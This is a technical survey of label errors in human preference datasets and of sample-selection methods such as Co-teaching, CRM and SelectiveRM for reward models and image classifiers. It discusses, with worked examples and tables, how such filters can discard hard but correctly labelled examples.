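The theory behind small-loss selection assumes that every image has one true class. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested the corresponding assumption for preferences on MultiPref and NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, which has three to five annotators per pair. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, and in HelpSteer2, 24% did. The public version of HelpSteer2 omitted pairs with high disagreement, so Zhang and colleagues had to restore them for the study.

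They then read a sample of the diverging pairs to find out why people disagreed. In more than 75% of cases, the reasons included the style or complexity of the responses, or a prompt with more than one reasonable interpretation. Length was the most common reason. One user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the annotators had to choose between answers of 356 and 53 words, where neither choice is a mistake. Errors in the responses contributed to 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. One annotator may notice such an error while others miss it, so the dissenting vote may be the right one.

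The Bradley–Terry formula can't represent opposed tastes, since it gives each response a single score. If half of users prefer response a by a margin of 3 and the other half prefer b by the same margin, the votes split evenly, just as they would if everyone were indifferent.

Zhang and colleagues tried to use reward models' small margins to pick out pairs on which people had strong and opposite preferences, which developers might want to set aside. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the Bradley–Terry models they trained scored between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than chance. A filter based on these models' margins would therefore probably treat one side's votes as correct and the other side's as errors. Models that predict a range of rewards for each response did better, scoring up to 0.65.

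### How much preference data is mislabelled?

The simplest estimates of label error come from agreement between annotators. Wang and colleagues cite agreement rates of 72.6% among OpenAI's labellers and about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers. If every pair had a true label and each annotator erred independently with probability e, two annotators would agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². The error rate would then be 16% for OpenAI and 25% for Anthropic. If Anthropic's researchers never erred, the crowd workers' error rate would be 37%. All three estimates are probably too high because they include differences of taste.

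Pan and colleagues instead used Cleanlab, the software for confident learning, to flag suspicious labels in five public datasets.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Items | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
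| SHP (Stanford Human Preferences) | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

The enormous range may be partly due to how Pan and colleagues prepared the data. Their reward models evaluate single responses, not pairs. The first three datasets include a score for each response, which they converted into a "high" or "low" label by splitting at the median. HH-RLHF records only which of two responses won, and they don't explain how they labelled its items. But *CLHA* (2024) lists four training subsets of HH-RLHF that total 160,800 pairs, exactly half of Pan and colleagues' 321,600 items. They evidently split each pair into two items, presumably labelling the chosen response as good and the rejected one as bad.

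Splitting pairs in this way makes correct labels look wrong, because whether a response wins depends on which response it is compared with. Suppose annotators always choose the better of two responses drawn at random. A response better than 70% of the alternatives will still lose 30% of its comparisons. Even a classifier with a perfect measure of each response's quality would contradict a quarter of the labels, and confident learning would flag about a sixth of all labels, although every label is correct.

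Wang and colleagues kept the HH-RLHF pairs intact and found that about 25% had a negative mean margin across ten reward models, whereas Cleanlab flagged 39% of items. But the reward models had trained on those same pairs, which probably lowered the 25% figure. The share close to one half for SHP, which draws on Reddit posts, is roughly what Cleanlab would flag if its classifier could not predict the labels at all.

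In all of these datasets, a flag shows that a model disagrees with a label, which doesn't confirm that the label is wrong. An inflated estimate of the error rate can do harm because some filters, including Pan and colleagues' SelectiveRM, use it to decide how much data to discard.

### Random flips shrink the margins

In 2024, Shen and colleagues tested how wrong labels affect reward models by deliberately flipping labels in four public preference datasets. They used four language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, which are small by today's standards. With 30% of the training labels flipped at random, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy on held-out pairs, and 14 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset kept more than 88%.

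These percentages make the models look somewhat better than they are, since guessing already gives 50% accuracy. If a model's best accuracy were 70%, random guessing would still achieve 71% of that. Even so, most of the reward models lost surprisingly little accuracy.

The models' confidence changed much more. As the share of flipped labels rose, the probabilities they gave the chosen responses moved towards 0.5. The arithmetic of random flips explains both results. If people prefer a response with probability P, and a share p of the labels is flipped, the response wins in the data with probability p + (1 − 2p)P. With 30% flips, a 95% preference becomes 68%, and the margin falls from 2.9 to 0.75. As long as p is below one half, the better response still wins more often, so a model with enough data can rank the two correctly.

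On UltraFeedback, the average gap between the reward model's confidence and its accuracy shrank from 0.183 to 0.086. This need not be an improvement, because a model that gave every response a probability of 0.5 would be useless but have no gap.

Random flips make margins too small, and removing dissenting votes makes them too large. Accuracy on held-out pairs can miss both distortions because it depends only on which response scores higher. Shen and colleagues also flipped labels uniformly, whereas real errors cluster on close pairs and sometimes follow a pattern, so their result is weak evidence of how well reward models withstand systematic errors.

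## Sample selection methods applied to reward models

Random label flips do little to reduce a reward model's accuracy, but filtering is worthwhile only if label errors harm the final language model. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) ran an early controlled test of this in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They treated the scores of an 11-billion-parameter reward model as the truth, corrupted its preferences by a chosen amount, and used DPO to train a much smaller language model on the corrupted preferences. They then used the reward model to measure how often the trained model's answers beat those of the same model before DPO.

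When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40% noise, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Even at 45% noise, the trained model won more than half of the comparisons.

The team corrupted the labels in three ways: flipping them at random, drawing them from the Bradley–Terry formula with adjustable randomness, and adding random noise to each response's score before comparing the two scores. The last two methods produce most of their errors on pairs with similar scores. At equal noise rates, all three did similar harm.

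Filtering helped only when the errors fell mostly on close pairs. The filter dropped pairs to which the large reward model gave similar scores, without checking which response was labelled as better. Random flips are as common among clear pairs as among close ones, so dropping close pairs left the share of wrong labels unchanged. In the other two versions, where errors were concentrated in close pairs, a cut-off of 80% confidence (a score margin of 1.39) removed more than half of the data and still raised the win rate. A cut-off of 99% left too little data and lowered the win rate.

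This result supports dropping close pairs when label errors occur where Bradley–Terry predicts. But the test favored the filter, because the same model defined the ground truth, selected the data and evaluated the outcome. In practice, a selector has to be trained on the same noisy labels it checks.

### Collaborative Reward Modeling

Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, adapted Co-teaching to reward modeling as Collaborative Reward Modeling (CRM). They first trained a reward model on HH-RLHF and recorded each pair's loss over the epochs. They labelled the half of the pairs with the lower average loss "robust" and the other half "non-robust". The "ambiguous" group, the half whose loss varied most, overlaps with both.

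They then trained a reward model on each group and used each reward model to train a language model. GPT-4 compared each language model's responses with those of a supervised fine-tuning baseline. The table leaves out ties.

| Pairs used for the reward model | Helpfulness: wins | Helpfulness: losses | Harmlessness: wins | Harmlessness: losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 40.7% | 21.6% | 64.3% | 17.7% |
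| All | 32.0% | 25.0% | 40.3% | 20.7% |
| Non-robust | 20.3% | 30.0% | 34.0% | 20.0% |
| Ambiguous | 25.3% | 47.4% | 23.3% | 18.0% |

Training on the low-loss half of the data worked better than training on all of it, so the high-loss, or non-robust, half did more harm than good. Some of its labels are plainly wrong, as in a pair where a user asks how to steal a neighbour's jewellery and the chosen response explains how. But the non-robust half can't consist mostly of such errors. On harmlessness, the language model trained with it still won more often than it lost, so many of the labels must have been correct. If about a quarter of HH-RLHF is mislabelled, as the negative margins found by Wang and colleagues suggest, at least half of the non-robust pairs have correct labels.

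CRM trains two reward models at once. At the start of each epoch, one of them scores every pair, and the algorithm sorts the dataset from the largest margin to the smallest, so training moves from easy pairs to hard ones. Within each batch, the models exchange low-loss pairs as in Co-teaching. Each selects a fixed 80% of the batch for the other, or 70% in the tests with the most noise. After training, CRM keeps the model that does better on held-out data. CRM also works with DPO, where two language models select pairs for each other by implicit reward.

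Sorting pairs by margin makes CRM drop a similar share of easy and hard pairs, instead of cutting off the high-loss end of the dataset. A pair's loss depends only on its margin, so the pairs in a sorted batch all have nearly the same loss, at least for the model whose margins set the order. The last batches contain the pairs with the most negative margins, and CRM still trains on most of them. This applies mainly to the second of the two epochs because, as the algorithm is written, the first ordering comes from models that have not yet trained on any preferences and is probably close to arbitrary.

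### Where CRM's gains come from

Zhang and colleagues flipped 20% or 40% of the HH-RLHF training labels at random and tested the reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark of pairs with known answers. They also removed parts of CRM to see what each contributed. The table gives accuracy as a percentage.

| Training method | No flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 66.53 | 65.78 | 64.42 |
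| One model filters by its own loss | 71.24 | 70.39 | 67.56 |
| One model, easy-to-hard order, no filter | 73.72 | 72.62 | 71.50 |
| Two models exchange pairs, no ordering | 75.06 | 74.11 | 72.25 |
| Full CRM | 77.63 | 76.19 | 74.36 |

CRM beat standard training by 9.9 points with 40% of the labels flipped and by 11.1 points with none flipped. Flipping 40% of the labels lowered the standard model's score by only 2.1 points, so removing those flips can't account for most of the gain. CRM may also be removing errors that were already in HH-RLHF. But sorting the pairs without discarding any gained 7.1 points at the highest noise level, so much of the improvement is available without filtering.

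The gain is also uneven. With 40% of labels flipped, CRM raised accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning pairs from 72% to 86%. Accuracy fell from 44% to 35% on its difficult chat pairs, well below the 50% expected from guessing, and by 2 points on safety. HH-RLHF consists of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, so it isn't obvious why cleaning it should help so much with reasoning. Accuracy on difficult chat pairs could have fallen because the filter removed correct labels on subtle distinctions, but the results don't establish this.

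Other tests show smaller gains. On held-out HH-RLHF pairs, CRM's advantage was 4.3 points with no labels flipped and 1.1 points with 40% flipped. On the RMB and RM-Bench benchmarks, it gained 1 to 4 points at the highest noise level. Zhang and colleagues also trained on HelpSteer3, which NVIDIA had already filtered carefully, without adding noise. CRM scored 74.7% on RewardBench, against 68.6% for standard training. This result is better evidence of practical value than the tests with random flips, but the gains on RMB and RM-Bench were again only 1 to 3 points.

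The share of examples discarded also matters. With 40% of labels flipped, discarding 30% of each batch gave 74.36%. Discarding 40%, the nominal noise rate, gave 69.79%, which is worse than sorting without a filter. Training on handwritten digits had tolerated the loss of more examples than the noise rate, but training on preference pairs evidently did not.

### Does a selector reinforce its own mistakes?

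The model that filtered by its own loss did worst of the CRM variants, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to confirmation bias. Having a second model does not fully explain the difference, because combining two independently trained reward models without filtering scored only 68.79% on the original labels, while exchanging pairs scored 75.06%.

The evidence for confirmation bias is still indirect. The model did 3 to 5 points better when it filtered by its own loss than with standard training, so any confirmation bias reduced the benefit of filtering without cancelling it. The gap between self-filtering and exchange without ordering was 3.8 points with no flips and 4.7 with 40% flips. It should have grown more if the model were mainly reinforcing flipped labels it had failed to catch. Final accuracy can't show whether a self-filtering model keeps more and more wrong labels, so a direct test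 would track those labels from epoch to epoch.

CRM is also not much better than an ordinary reward model at detecting wrong labels. With 40% of the labels flipped, Zhang and colleagues flagged the 40% of pairs with the highest loss at the end of training. Of the pairs flagged using CRM, 83% had flipped labels, compared with 78% for standard training. In a set of 100 pairs, CRM would catch 33 of the 40 flips and wrongly flag 7 of the 60 unflipped pairs, while the standard model would catch 31 and wrongly flag 9.

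*TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison using simulated robot arms trained from preferences between short clips of behaviour. It used three reward models arranged in a ring, each selecting low-loss pairs for the next. On a hammering task with 40% of the labels flipped, the ring did best, models that filtered by their own loss came second, and a system with no filter did worst, the same order as in CRM. The result is also easier to trust, because the researchers could check whether the robot had completed its task.

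About 80% of the labels the ring selected were correct, up from 60% in the full data. But it selected only 60% of the pairs, so it must have discarded about a fifth of the correct labels.

Huang and colleagues also tested the ring on labeling errors they had not injected. They asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, which can interpret images, to compare clips of a robot opening a drawer, and 36% of its labels were wrong. The robot succeeded about 90% of the time with the ring and expert demonstrations, compared with about 40% for an unfiltered system that also had a demonstration. On the other two tasks, up to half of Gemini's labels were wrong, and the ring performed poorly too.

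*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), an earlier robotics method, relies on a single selector. It drops pairs whose loss exceeds a moving threshold. If the loss exceeds 6.9, which means that the model gives the recorded choice a probability below 0.001, it reverses the label and trains on the reversed version. A confidently mistaken selector would therefore create new errors. To reduce this risk, *RIME* first trains the reward model to predict a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, which requires no human labels. On a button-pressing task with 30% wrong labels, the robot succeeded 80% of the time with this pretraining and 65% without it. Results varied widely between runs, but the direction of the difference is consistent with early mistakes accumulating.

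### Mistakes that two models share

Exchanging samples protects a model only from mistakes that its partner doesn't make. Suppose each of two models misses 20% of the wrong labels. If their misses are independent, each model would have caught 80% of the wrong labels it receives from the other. If they miss the same labels, each receives the same errors it would have selected for itself, and exchange is no better than self-filtering.

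Reward models are likely to share mistakes because developers rarely train them from scratch. In the main CRM experiments, both models began as the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model. In Co-teaching, by contrast, the two image networks start from different random weights.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how starting from the same pretrained model affects reward models' errors. They pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in their random seed, and trained five reward models from each copy. All 25 had similar accuracy on ordinary held-out pairs. The researchers then used one reward model to pick the best of several answers and scored its choice with the others. Reward models from the same pretrained copy scored these answers much higher than those from other copies did. Much of the error therefore came from pretraining, and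 training again on the same preferences with a new seed did not remove it.

Combining reward models from different copies worked better, but some errors remained because all the models made them. For example, when Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, it overused formulaic answer formats with every combination of reward models they used.

Reward models trained on the same preference data can also differ in their values because they start from different base models. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, including one of each that the same developer had trained on the same preferences. When asked to score one-word answers to what the greatest thing ever is, the Llama-based model scored "Freedom" highest, while the Gemma-based model favored variations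 of "Love". Two Llama models exchanging pairs would probably share this leaning, and neither would flag labels that agree with it.

Pairing different base models might therefore make exchange more effective, but CRM's results only weakly support this. A 3-billion-parameter Llama paired with a Qwen of the same size scored 78.76% on RewardBench, compared with 77.63% for two Llamas and 77.22% for two Qwens. With larger models, the mixed pair scored 85.12%, higher than two Llamas (81.23%) but lower than two Qwens (86.17%).

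Even two models with different origins learn from the same labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers errors that arise when annotators' condition shifts their judgement in a consistent direction. It argues that reward models are likely to absorb these errors because they can learn to reward whatever features the shifted labels favour. Once both models have learned the pattern, the wrong labels have a small loss in each.

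Training together can also make two models more alike. *How does Disagreement Help Generalization against Label Corruption?* (2019) reports that the two networks in Co-teaching gradually converge, until the method works like a single network selecting its own data. The paper's remedy is to train only on examples where the networks' predictions disagree. CRM's ordering is meant instead to keep the two models equally capable, so that a weaker one doesn't pass on its errors. Equally capable models can still make different mistakes, and the similar final scores of CRM's two models don't show whether they erred on the same pairs.

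### SelectiveRM

Pan and colleagues replace the second model with evidence from similar responses. Their method, SelectiveRM, uses optimal transport, a mathematical technique for matching two sets of items at the lowest total cost. One set contains the recorded labels and the other the reward model's current predictions. The cost of matching the label of response i to the prediction for response j is

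C(i, j) = ‖z(i) − z(j)‖² + loss(label of i, prediction for j).

Here z is a list of numbers from an existing language model or reward model that represents the prompt and response. The first term is small when two responses are similar, and the second is small when the label agrees with the prediction. A label therefore has a close match if it agrees with the prediction for its own response or for a similar one.

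Matching every label would force the model to fit the wrong ones too, so SelectiveRM matches only a fraction κ of them and ignores the rest. Pan and colleagues set κ to one minus Cleanlab's estimate of the noise rate, then train the model to reduce the loss on the matches.

Suppose four responses are so similar that the distances between them are negligible. Their labels are 1, 1, 1 and 0, where 1 means "high quality", and the model's predicted probabilities of a 1 are 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. Ordinary training compares each label with its own prediction, for a total loss of 2.74. The complete matching with the lowest loss pairs the 0 with the prediction of 0.8, for a total of 1.93. If κ is three quarters, the solver matches the three 1s to the three predictions of 0.9 and leaves out the 0, which reduces the loss to 0.32.

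This removes the 0 if it is a mistake, but it also removes a correct 0 if the fourth response contains a subtle error that only a careful annotator noticed, because the response would still resemble its neighbours.

Pan and colleagues compared SelectiveRM with 15 older methods for noisy labels. They trained on flipped labels, tested on unflipped ones, and reported R², the share of the variation in the test labels that the predictions explain. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than always predicting the average.

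| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.087 | 0.395 | 0.642 |
| Co-teaching | 0.119 | 0.416 | 0.671 |
| ILDE, the best older method | 0.275 | 0.456 | 0.752 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.308 | 0.461 | 0.772 |

Co-teaching was the second weakest of the older methods on HelpSteer, while ILDE, which smooths the labels, came close to SelectiveRM. The set-up may have put Co-teaching at a disadvantage, because every method trained only a small three-layer network on fixed features from an existing reward model. Two such networks share the same features, so they are even less likely to make different mistakes than two full reward models.

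Most of SelectiveRM's gain came from leaving labels out. R² on HelpSteer was 0.279 with that step but no measure of similarity, compared with 0.259 with similarity but a complete matching. The final language model improved modestly when Pan and colleagues used the reward models to train Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. The share of safe responses on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, was 72.7% with a plainly trained reward model and 74.5% with SelectiveRM.

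The experiments also leave out much of what makes preference data difficult. The reward models rated single responses as high or low instead of comparing two. The features came from a model that had already been trained on human preferences, although SelectiveRM showed similar gains with features from Qwen and Llama models. Pan and colleagues argue that real errors depend on the example, but their main test flipped 20% of the labels uniformly at random. Such flips are relatively easy to find because they contradict the labels of similar responses. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail when errors follow a pattern that resembles a genuine preference.

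The mathematical guarantee has a related gap. Pan and colleagues prove an upper limit on the model's error against the true labels, but only for the examples that SelectiveRM selects. The excluded examples may include correct labels that the model most needed to learn from. The R² values don't rule out this loss because they average over the whole test set, and a filter could improve the average even if it removed every correct label of some uncommon kind.

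## Why small-loss selection discards hard but correct examples

A wrong label can give an image a large loss, but a correctly labeled image can have an equally large loss if it is unusual or closely resembles images of another class.

### How the losses overlap

Suppose a network has trained for a few epochs on 1,000 images, 200 of them with wrong labels. With invented numbers, the losses might look like this:

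| Loss | Right labels | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 640 | 10 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 80 | 20 |
| 1 to 2 | 50 | 60 |
| Above 2 | 30 | 110 |

On a graph of the losses, the correct labels would form a tall peak near zero with a long tail to the right, and the wrong labels would form a low, wide hump that overlaps the tail. A cut-off at 1 keeps 720 correct labels and 30 wrong ones, so 96% of the selected labels are correct. It also discards 80 correct labels, all from the images that the network fits worst. Moving the cut-off to 2 recovers 50 of them but lets in 60 more wrong labels.

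Real losses overlap in a similar way. *Regularly Truncated M-estimators for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023) plots the losses on CIFAR-10 with 30% instance-dependent noise. The share of correct labels fell more or less steadily as the loss rose, and some incorrect labels had small losses.

Pan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking*, looked for a signal that separates correctly labelled examples from mislabelled ones with similar losses. In the version of CIFAR-10N with 40% wrong labels, some correctly labelled dogs had losses as large as those of cats mislabelled "dog". But early in training, the probability of "dog" rose faster than that of any other class for the real dogs, while the probability of "cat" rose slightly faster for the mislabelled cats. Their method, Confidence Tracking, adds a rejected image to the selection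 if the gaps between its label's probability and each other class's probability all show a statistically significant upward trend.

The mixture model from DivideMix selected only 69% of the correct labels on CIFAR-100, averaged over four kinds of noise. Adding Confidence Tracking raised this to 82% without letting in noticeably more wrong labels, and test accuracy rose from 64.8% to 67.0%.

### Evidence that hard examples are useful

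*Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz et al., 2020) maps the examples in language datasets by confidence and variability. Confidence is the average probability the model gives an example's label across training epochs, and variability is the standard deviation of that probability. Most examples are easy to learn, with high confidence and low variability. Those with low confidence and low variability are hard to learn, and those with high variability are ambiguous to the model.

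The researchers then trained the language model RoBERTa-large on different thirds of WinoGrande, a set of sentences that each have a gap and two candidate words to fill it. They tested it on held-out WinoGrande sentences and on an older, separately written set of similar problems.

| Training data | Accuracy on WinoGrande | Accuracy on the older set |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 79.7% | 86.0% |
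| Random third | 73.3% | 85.6% |
| Highest-confidence third | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| Hard-to-learn third | 77.9% | 87.2% |
| Most ambiguous third | 78.7% | 87.6% |

Training on the highest-confidence third of WinoGrande, which is roughly what small-loss selection would choose, gave worse results than training on a random third. However, WinoGrande's labels had been rigorously checked, so its hard examples contained few errors. Easy examples are also necessary. A model trained on only the most ambiguous 17% of the data did no better than chance, but it learned successfully when easy examples replaced a tenth of that data.

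Swayamdipta and colleagues tested whether low confidence identifies wrong labels. They flipped the labels of 1% of WinoGrande's examples, choosing only easy ones, and trained a simple classifier to detect the flips from confidence alone. It separated flipped from unflipped examples perfectly. They then ran it on the original labels, and two of the researchers re-annotated a sample without seeing the existing labels. Only 67% of the flagged examples were mislabelled or ambiguous. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the figure was 76%. The rest were hard examples with clear, correct labels.

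### Feldman's argument for memorising rare examples

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) gives a theoretical reason why discarding such examples lowers accuracy. He treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. For example, the class "bird" includes different species photographed close up, in foliage or against the sky. He assumes that a network can't predict reliably on some subpopulations until it has trained on at least one example from them. In a long-tailed dataset, where rare subpopulations together make up much of the data, many subpopulations have exactly one example. The network can fit that example only by memorising its label, because nothing else in the data implies it.

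Whether memorising an example from a rare subpopulation improves test accuracy depends on how rare the subpopulation is. With n training examples, a subpopulation that makes up about 1/n of all images has a fair chance of reappearing in a test set, while a much rarer one almost never will. A single example isn't enough to distinguish the two cases, so a network must memorise examples of both kinds to benefit from the first.

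If α is a subpopulation's frequency, the expected cost of failing to fit an example that is the only one of its kind is

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)].

When a subpopulation appears exactly once in the training data, failing to fit that example raises the expected error in proportion to the average frequency of such subpopulations. Feldman works out a case with 50,000 subpopulations and n = 50,000 examples, in which the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. The average frequency is then about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation. With ten equally common classes, a network that fits none of these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the lowest achievable rate of 15%.

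This calculation assumes correct labels. When labels can be wrong, Feldman multiplies the added error by how much more likely the recorded label is to be right than the next most likely label. With two possible labels, this margin is 0.8 if 90% of the labels are right, but only 0.1 if 55% are. The case for keeping rare examples is therefore weaker if annotators often mislabel them. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) also warns that memorising wrong labels may harm a model when the noise rate is high.

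*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) tested the theory by training thousands of networks on random 70% subsets of standard image datasets. Each training image's memorisation score was the chance that a network predicts the image's label after training on it, minus the chance after training without it. Networks often misclassify high-scoring images until they train on them, so small-loss selection is likely to reject these images.

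On ImageNet, a photograph dataset with 1,000 classes, about 32% of the images had a score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 2.6. The high-scoring images were more useful on average, even though some were outliers or mislabelled.

Feldman and Zhang searched CIFAR-100 for memorised training images that each strongly improved accuracy on a particular test image. They found 1,015 pairs of such training and test images. The pairs involved 888 test images, 774 of which depended strongly on just one training image. Removing the training images in these pairs lowered overall accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%, and accuracy on the 888 test images from 72% to 45%. Some of this effect is an artefact, because the most strongly linked pairs were almost always near-duplicates or photographs taken together. But more than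 80% of the pairs had weaker links, and most of those were similar-looking images from different sets of photographs.

### CNLCU: giving rejected examples another try

Selection can also keep a correct example's loss large. If the selector rejects an unusual image early in training, the network doesn't train on it and may never learn to fit it. *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Xia, Liu and colleagues, 2021) therefore distinguishes two causes of a large loss: the label is wrong, or the example belongs to an underrepresented group and the network has not yet trained on it.

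Their method, CNLCU, keeps Co-teaching's two networks and its schedule for how much to select. But instead of the current loss, it ranks examples by the lower end of a confidence interval for the average loss, and selects those with the lowest scores:

score = average of log(1 + ℓ + ℓ²/2) − σ²(t + σ² log(2t)/t²) / (n − σ²).

The average covers an example's last t losses, ℓ is one of those losses, n is the number of times the networks selected the example in that period, and σ² is a constant tuned on held-out data. The logarithm reduces the effect of occasional very large losses. For example, a loss of 3 counts as 2.1. The second term is subtracted, which favours examples the networks have seldom selected.

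With t = 5 and σ² = 0.1, the largest value the researchers tried, the deduction is 0.10 for an example selected all five times and 0.56 for one selected once. An image with an average loss of 1.4 that was selected once scores 0.84. An image with an average loss of 1.2 that was selected every time scores 1.10, so the first image ranks ahead of it. If the first image's label is right, its loss should then fall quickly with training.

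As printed, this formula fails for examples that have not been selected recently, because the deduction becomes negative and pushes them further down the ranking. A second version of CNLCU, which removes outlying losses before averaging, avoids this problem because its deduction grows without limit as n approaches zero.

Xia and colleagues compared the first version with Co-teaching on CIFAR-10 under ten combinations of noise type and rate. The first version was 1.1 points more accurate on average, with gains ranging from zero to 2.2 points. On Clothing1M, which has real label errors, it reached 71.4% accuracy in a single run, against 69.4% for Co-teaching. Its largest gain, nearly 30 points over every other method, was on a version of MNIST with very few examples of half the digits.

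CNLCU's gains over Co-teaching on ordinary datasets did not hold up when Pan and colleagues reran both methods with a different network for their tests of Confidence Tracking. Over eight settings on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, CNLCU averaged 75.8% accuracy and Co-teaching 76.0%. CNLCU was 0.9 points better with human label errors in CIFAR-10 but 3 points worse with patterned label errors in CIFAR-100.

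SELFIE, a method by Song, Kim and Lee (2019), recovers some rejected examples by changing their labels. If the network has consistently predicted the same class for an example, SELFIE adopts that class as the label and trains on the example. This helps when the original label was wrong, but if the network consistently misclassifies a hard, correctly labeled example, SELFIE replaces the right label with a wrong one.

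### Wrong labels that are easy to learn

Small-loss selection also makes the opposite mistake, keeping wrong labels that the network learns early. In *Enhancing Sample Selection Against Label Noise by Cutting Mislabeled Easy Examples*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) show that these labels do more harm than other wrong labels. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 40% instance-dependent noise, or 20,000 wrong labels and 30,000 right ones. For each wrong label, they recorded when the network first predicted it in two consecutive epochs. They then divided the wrong labels into five groups of 4,000, from earliest to latest, and trained a new network on each group combined with all the right labels.

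All five training sets had the same noise rate, about 12%, but the network trained with the earliest-learned errors had the lowest test accuracy. The researchers also estimated how much each wrong label increased the loss on clean held-out images, and this harm score averaged 4.96 for the earliest-learned group and 3.01 for the latest.

These errors are easy to learn because the images resemble the wrong class. For example, one image labelled "ship" shows an aeroplane against the sea. In a version of the dataset with 20% noise, 54% of the early-learned errors were closer to the centre of the wrong class than to the centre of the true class in the network's internal representation, compared with 5% of the other errors.

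Yuan and colleagues' remedy, Early Cutting, uses a later version of the network to check the examples learned first:

1. Select the examples whose labels the network learned earliest, then take the earliest two thirds of these.
2. Evaluate them with the network from the epoch at which it begins to overfit.
3. Remove those that meet three conditions: their loss is in the top 10%, the network's confidence in its own prediction is in the top 20%, and the loss is among the 20% least sensitive to small changes in the image.

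If an example meets these conditions, the later network confidently and stably predicts a class other than its label. The researchers applied this check to the examples selected by *Late Stopping* (2023), which ranks examples by how long the network takes to learn their labels. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 with 40% noise.

| Type of error | Accuracy without the check | Accuracy with it | Images removed | Share mislabelled |
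|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random class | 89.4% | 89.7% | 98 | 56% |
| Similar class | 84.3% | 84.9% | 191 | 95% |
| One fixed wrong class | 84.7% | 85.9% | 161 | 46% |
| Dependent on the image | 83.1% | 84.3% | 300 | 91% |

The check was most precise when the wrong labels came from similar classes or depended on the image. In the third row, it removed 74 wrong labels and 87 correct ones from tens of thousands of selected examples. A gain of 1.2 points is surprisingly large for so small a change. Chance may account for part of it, since Yuan and colleagues don't report the spread between runs for this test.

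In a wider comparison on CIFAR-100 with human labeling errors, the full method reached 66.5% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for the next best method. But it also trained two networks on each other's predictions and averaged their weights over time, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the check.

Early Cutting may also remove hard but correct examples, since a network can confidently predict the wrong label for those too. Yuan and colleagues expect this to do little harm, because the examples learned first are mostly redundant. They acknowledge that with severe noise or very rare classes, the check may fail to distinguish mislabelled easy examples from correct examples of a rare class.

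### What a fair test requires

To find out whether a filter discards hard but correct examples, researchers need true labels that don't come from the selector. They also need realistic errors, since artificial ones are easier to detect.

The test should then report retention rates by difficulty. In the invented example at the start of this section, a loss cut-off of 1 keeps 90% of all correct labels but none of the 80 that the network fits worst. Difficulty must be measured independently of the selector's loss, for example by annotator disagreement or a score from networks trained on clean labels. Otherwise the filter will appear to discard hard examples simply because the test defines "hard" as having a large loss.

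A test of the filter should measure accuracy on hard test cases and compare the filter with random removal of the same number of examples. Average accuracy can greatly understate the harm to those cases. In Feldman and Zhang's experiment on CIFAR-100, average accuracy fell by 2.5 points while accuracy on the affected test images fell by 27 points.

Most of what such a test needs already exists for CIFAR-100. Human annotators have relabelled its training images, with many errors, and Feldman and Zhang have published memorisation scores for them. Researchers would first have to check the original labels of the highest-scoring images by hand, because some of those labels are wrong too. They could then run a filter on the human labels, compare how often it keeps correctly labelled images with low and high scores, and measure accuracy on the 888 test images.

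## Whether preference filters discard hard but correct pairs

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 preference pairs, 800 easy and 200 hard. Annotators mislabeled 5% of the easy pairs and 35% of the hard ones. A selector predicts the correct label for every easy pair but for only 60% of the hard ones, and its errors are independent of the annotators' errors. The filter drops every pair whose label differs from the selector's prediction.

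| Pairs | Before | Dropped | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, right label | 760 | 0 | 760 |
| Easy, wrong label | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Hard, right label | 130 | 52 | 78 |
| Hard, wrong label | 70 | 42 | 28 |
| All | 1,000 | 134 | 866 |

The filter discards 40% of the correctly labeled hard pairs. They make up 52 of the 134 pairs it drops, which together are 13% of the data. This loss is not visible in the error rates, which fall from 11% to 3% overall and from 35% to 26% among the hard pairs.

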